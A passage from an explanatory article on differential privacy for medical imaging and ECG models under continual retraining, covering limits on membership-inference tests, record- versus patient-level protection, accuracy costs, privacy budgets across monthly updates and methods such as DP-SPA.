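This limit applies to every possible test, including the likelihood-ratio attack. If the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% and delta is 0.00001, the test can detect at most 0.27% of members when epsilon is 1, 2.0% when it is 3, and 14.8% when it is 5. If one in ten candidates were a member, at most 23% of positive results would be correct when epsilon is 1, compared with about 93% for Askari and Golnari's most exposed model.

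Once epsilon reaches about 7, the formula's limit exceeds 100%, so it has no effect at this false-positive rate. Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, but at an epsilon of 8 it is 99.97%. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do less well. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) cites several experiments that linked the budget to the success of actual attacks. A model with a large epsilon may therefore be hard to attack, but the developer has to test the model to show this.

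### Protecting a record or a patient

How much the guarantee is worth to a patient depends on what D′ leaves out. With record-level protection, D′ lacks one record, such as a single radiograph. With patient-level protection, it lacks everything from one patient. Most researchers and companies use record-level protection because it is simpler, according to Knolle and colleagues, but it gets weaker as a patient contributes more records. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, give a general formula. If one record has a budget of ε and δ, then k records together have a budget of

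k × ε and δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

A privacy guarantee with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00001 for each radiograph weakens to an epsilon of 10 and a delta of about 0.13 for a patient with ten radiographs.

In their September 2026 study, Knolle and colleagues tested whether either kind of protection prevents memorisation bias, the shift in a returning patient's results towards their earlier state of health. They trained 200 models for each combination of their two electrocardiogram datasets and four epsilons (1, 10, 100 and 1,000). To save computing time, they used models with 1.9 million parameters instead of 14 million.

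Record-level protection reduced but did not remove the bias. Even at an epsilon of 1, predictions shifted for a substantial share of future records. At the largest epsilons, some shifts exceeded 40 percentage points. With patient-level protection, the Beth Israel Deaconess data had no affected future records at epsilons of 1, 10 and 100, and two at 1,000. The Massachusetts General data had none at any setting.

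The formal guarantee can't explain the good results at ε = 100 and 1,000, because a bound of e^100 is far too large to limit anything. Clipping and noise apparently prevent the bias in practice even when ε is too large for the guarantee to ensure it. The group also kept only one record per patient to provide patient-level protection, which may have helped.

A model without the bias can still have memorised its training data. At an epsilon of 1,000, patient-level protection left a detectable effect on 74,070 of the earlier Beth Israel Deaconess records, so a membership test might still succeed on some of them. Patient-level protection also weakens if a hospital registers the same person twice or if relatives have very similar records. The group did not repeat these experiments on chest radiographs.

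### What the protection costs in accuracy

The September study, which Georg Kaissis co-wrote, reports that diagnostic performance fell as protection increased. Public statements about the *Nature* article on membership inference made this loss sound negligible. In TUM's press release, Kaissis said that differential privacy makes small modifications that "do not affect the model's calculations". Physics World wrote that it makes attacks less effective "while maintaining the model's diagnostic accuracy".

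That study probably overstates how much patient-level protection reduces accuracy. It kept only each patient's most recent training record, which cut the Beth Israel Deaconess set from 475,512 records to 146,332 and the Massachusetts General set from 6,147,511 to 1,767,104. Part of the loss in accuracy therefore came from discarding about 70% of the data. The researchers also chose their training settings at an epsilon of 100 and did not adjust them for the other epsilon values.

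A less wasteful method would keep all of a patient's records and clip their combined gradient. Another option is to merge each patient's records into one, as *Learning to Diagnose Privately* did with radiology reports, though this is easier with text than with images.

The best recent evidence on chest radiographs comes from *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026), a study of 591,884 images from five datasets in four countries. The researchers trained the same kind of model from five starting points to detect five findings. The table gives the AUC averaged over the datasets. The last column gives the AUC for the sex or age group with the lowest value.

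| Starting point | No privacy | Epsilon up to 9 | Epsilon up to 1 | Lowest group, epsilon up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.498 |
| Labelled everyday photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 | 0.613 |
| Unlabelled web images | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 | 0.663 |
| Chest radiographs | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 | 0.782 |
| Chest radiographs, with private pretraining | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 | 0.697 |

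Differential privacy reduced performance by 0.051 with the best starting point and by 0.178 with everyday photographs. Even the smaller loss would matter in a clinic, since average sensitivity fell from 81.0% to 77.9% and specificity from 78.1% to 72.1%. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had a given finding, the private model would miss about 22 instead of 19 and raise 251 false alarms instead of 197.

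With the best starting point, relaxing epsilon from 1 to 9 recovered only 0.009 of the AUC, and it removes any useful limit on how well a membership test with few false alarms can work. A developer with a good starting point therefore has little reason to choose the weaker setting. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra parameters, helped more. In tests on two of the datasets at an epsilon of 1, it cut the AUC loss from 0.038 to 0.018 on one and from 0.055 to 0.025 on the other.

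The public statements are closer to the truth for a model that is pretrained on chest radiographs and then trains few parameters. But the epsilon for the later training does not protect the patients whose radiographs were used in pretraining. The pretraining that worked best used 153,255 images of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. Protecting those patients too, with an epsilon of 7.93, lowered the final AUC by about another 0.05.

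The group protected single radiographs rather than patients. Its results therefore show how much performance is lost with the kind of protection that failed to prevent memorisation bias in the electrocardiogram study. It is still unclear how much would be lost with patient-level protection on a large radiograph collection.

The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* shows how much the loss of accuracy varies between tasks. In the studies it collects, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.4% for chest CT at an epsilon of 8, but from 88% to 78% for brain MRI at an epsilon of 5.6. For skin photographs, it fell from 69% to 61% at an epsilon of 10 and to about 43% at an epsilon of 3.

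### Small groups and small datasets

A poor starting point harms performance most when the dataset is small. On the radiograph study's smallest dataset, which had 12,000 training images, the AUC of the model first trained on everyday photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594 at an epsilon of 1. The AUC of the model first trained on chest radiographs fell only from 0.943 to 0.905. The starting point therefore matters to a company whose monthly update sets are small.

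Privacy affected some groups of patients more than others, but the differences were not dramatic. Patients aged 70 or over usually had the lowest AUC. With the best starting point, privacy widened the gap between the best and worst age groups from 0.039 to 0.044. With unlabelled web images, the gap grew from 0.050 to 0.062, but with labelled photographs it shrank slightly, from 0.066 to 0.062. A gap can also shrink because the model has become bad for everyone.

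Older patients are common in hospitals, so these figures are weak evidence about patients with rare conditions or from small minorities. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* cites earlier evidence that the noise reduces accuracy more for under-represented groups, as we would expect from the example of the three heart recorders. Knolle and colleagues cite research by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that a model has to memorise some unusual examples to perform as well as possible on rare cases. If so, better engineering can reduce the conflict between protecting these patients' privacy and diagnosing them accurately, but can't remove it.

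The conflict affects continual learning in particular because developers often retrain a model to teach it something new. In seven of the 100 private runs in the radiograph study, the model was best after its first pass through the data. All seven runs had started from models already trained on chest radiographs. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think further training moved these capable models away from their starting point faster than the noisy gradients could improve them. If a company updates a good model every month under strict privacy, some updates might add nothing useful.

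### Adding up a year of updates

Each update that uses a patient's data also uses more of that patient's budget. Zero-concentrated differential privacy makes this easy to count. It gives each update a cost called rho (ρ), and a patient's total cost is the sum of the rhos for every update that used the patient's data. A formula then converts the total into epsilon:

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

Suppose each monthly update has a rho of 0.02 and delta is 0.00001, so ln(1/δ) is about 11.5. Epsilon for one update is then 0.02 + 2 × √(0.02 × 11.5), or 0.98. If twelve updates all use the same patient's data, the total rho is 0.24 and epsilon is 3.56. The last column shows the most a membership test could detect at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

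| Updates that use the patient's data | Total rho | Epsilon | Limit on true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.27% |
| 12 | 0.24 | 3.56 | 3.5% |
| 24 | 0.48 | 5.18 | 17.8% |
| 60 | 1.20 | 8.63 | No useful limit |

Adding the twelve monthly epsilons would have given 11.8, a much higher total than this accounting gives. But a patient whose data the company used every month for five years would still end up with almost no formal protection, even though every update had an epsilon below 1.

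In *CANAL*, Butt, Feng and Tian (2026) found the same problem inside a single training run. They studied hospitals that share a model's intermediate features instead of scans. Earlier methods added fresh noise to these features at every training step, so each step used more of the budget. Butt and colleagues add noise once, store the noisy features and reuse them. Reuse takes up no more of the budget because no later step goes back to the original features. They also point out that settings calculated from private data, such as clipping limits, can leak information and must count towards the budget.

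### When the costs do not add up

If the company uses the January radiograph only in January's update, later updates don't use any more of the radiograph's privacy budget. February's update starts from the already protected model and adds only other patients' images. No calculation based on the protected model can weaken the original guarantee.

*Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a whole series of updates. If each record belongs to exactly one update, epsilon for the series is the largest epsilon of any single update rather than their sum. In the example above, the January radiograph would still have an epsilon of 0.98 after a year. The guarantee covers all the released versions together, so it also limits what an attacker can learn about that radiograph by comparing them.

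A replay buffer breaks the condition because it reuses old images in later updates. If the January radiograph stays in the buffer all year, its epsilon rises to 3.56. A developer might avoid this by borrowing the idea from *CANAL* and filling the buffer with embeddings after adding noise to them once. Butt and colleagues did not test this, and enough noise to protect a single patient's embedding might make it useless for training.

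Returning patients also break the condition. The woman's January and June radiographs are separate records in separate updates, so each still has an epsilon of 0.98. But her epsilon as a patient, which covers both, is 1.40. If she had a scan every month, it would reach 3.56 by the end of the year, even without a replay buffer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not directly establish user-level privacy for someone who contributes records to different updates.

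Screening programmes have many such patients. Germany's national breast cancer screening programme uses an AI model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now serves, according to Knolle and colleagues. If the developer retrained that model after every round of screening, many of the same women would appear in successive update sets.

### Methods designed for continual training

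Liu and colleagues also found that private training makes a model forget more. They trained a model on 20 groups of everyday photographs in turn, with an epsilon of 3. It learned each group about as well as a model trained without differential privacy. But after 15 further updates, its accuracy on an earlier group averaged 44.2%, compared with 51.2% for the model without it. Developers who use differential privacy therefore have more reason to use a replay buffer, which would weaken the privacy protection.

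Their method, DP-SPA, reduces forgetting without storing old images. It builds on low-rank adaptation, which represents the change to a large grid of parameters as the product of two much smaller grids, B and A. If the program adds noise to both, the errors multiply. Suppose B and A were the single numbers 2 and 3, and noise added 0.5 to each. Their product would be 8.75 instead of 6. If only B received noise, the product would be 7.5.

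DP-SPA therefore fixes A before each update and trains only B. It chooses half of A from the directions in which earlier updates changed the model most, and the other half from directions that were important in the original public model. After training, it shrinks any new change that would interfere strongly with an earlier one. Choosing A and shrinking changes depend only on public information or on models that are already protected, so these steps use none of the privacy budget.

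The table shows accuracy on all the photographs after 20 updates on one of the datasets.

| Method | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in both grids | 3.3% | 45.8% |
| A fixed, noise only in B | 34.5% | 64.5% |
| DP-SPA | 48.7% | 68.1% |

Most of the gain comes from keeping the matrix A fixed, which any developer using low-rank adaptation could do. The results may not hold for radiographs, which look much more alike than the 200 kinds of object in this test.

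Chan and colleagues, in an ICML paper, address the different problem of hiding whether someone took part at all. Suppose a company retrains after every 1,000 images. If the woman had never had her January radiograph, every later image would move up one place. The first image of each later batch would then fall into the batch before it, so every later update would change slightly. Standard proofs don't cover this, because they assume that only one update changes.

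Their solution is to make the size of each batch random, between a minimum U and twice that number. The random boundaries stop the effect of adding or removing one image from spreading beyond two neighbouring batches. The guarantee covers every released version of the model and the timing of the releases. It also holds if later data depend on earlier versions, as they would in a hospital where radiologists correct the model's marks.

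The method delays retraining until a minimum batch, U, has accumulated. U is inversely proportional to the part of epsilon set aside for batching, so halving that part doubles the minimum batch. A company that collects thousands of images a month may hardly notice the delay, but a hospital that wants to retrain after every few corrections would have to wait. The method protects one act of participation, such as one radiograph. For a patient who returns, the budget grows according to the formula for k records.

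### An epsilon of 1,434

A developer can also report a small epsilon that leaves out most of the training. Parampottupadam, Coşğun and colleagues (2025), in *Inclusive Federated Learning Through Compliance-Weighted Noise Allocation in Healthcare AI*, simulated 16 hospitals that trained a model together over 50 rounds. In each round, the central server took the model from each hospital and trained it with differential privacy for one pass through a small dataset of its own. The group first reported an epsilon of 2 to 6 for one pass, but the server made 800 passes through the same images. When the group counted every pass, epsilon was about 513 for chest radiographs and 1,434 for breast ultrasound images.

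The ultrasound figure was higher mainly because the server had only 49 of those images and used 32 in each training step. Picking a few images at random from many gives patients some extra protection, because any one image probably isn't in the batch. Here, each batch contained most of the images. Enlarging the server's dataset to 156 images halved epsilon to about 717, which is still about a hundred times the level at which the limit on membership tests disappears.

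No patient lost privacy as a result, because the server's images came from public research collections. Under the same calculation, private scans would have had practically no formal protection. Even a small total would not have helped the patients of the 16 hospitals, because the guarantee covered only the server's images. The researchers openly corrected their earlier figure.
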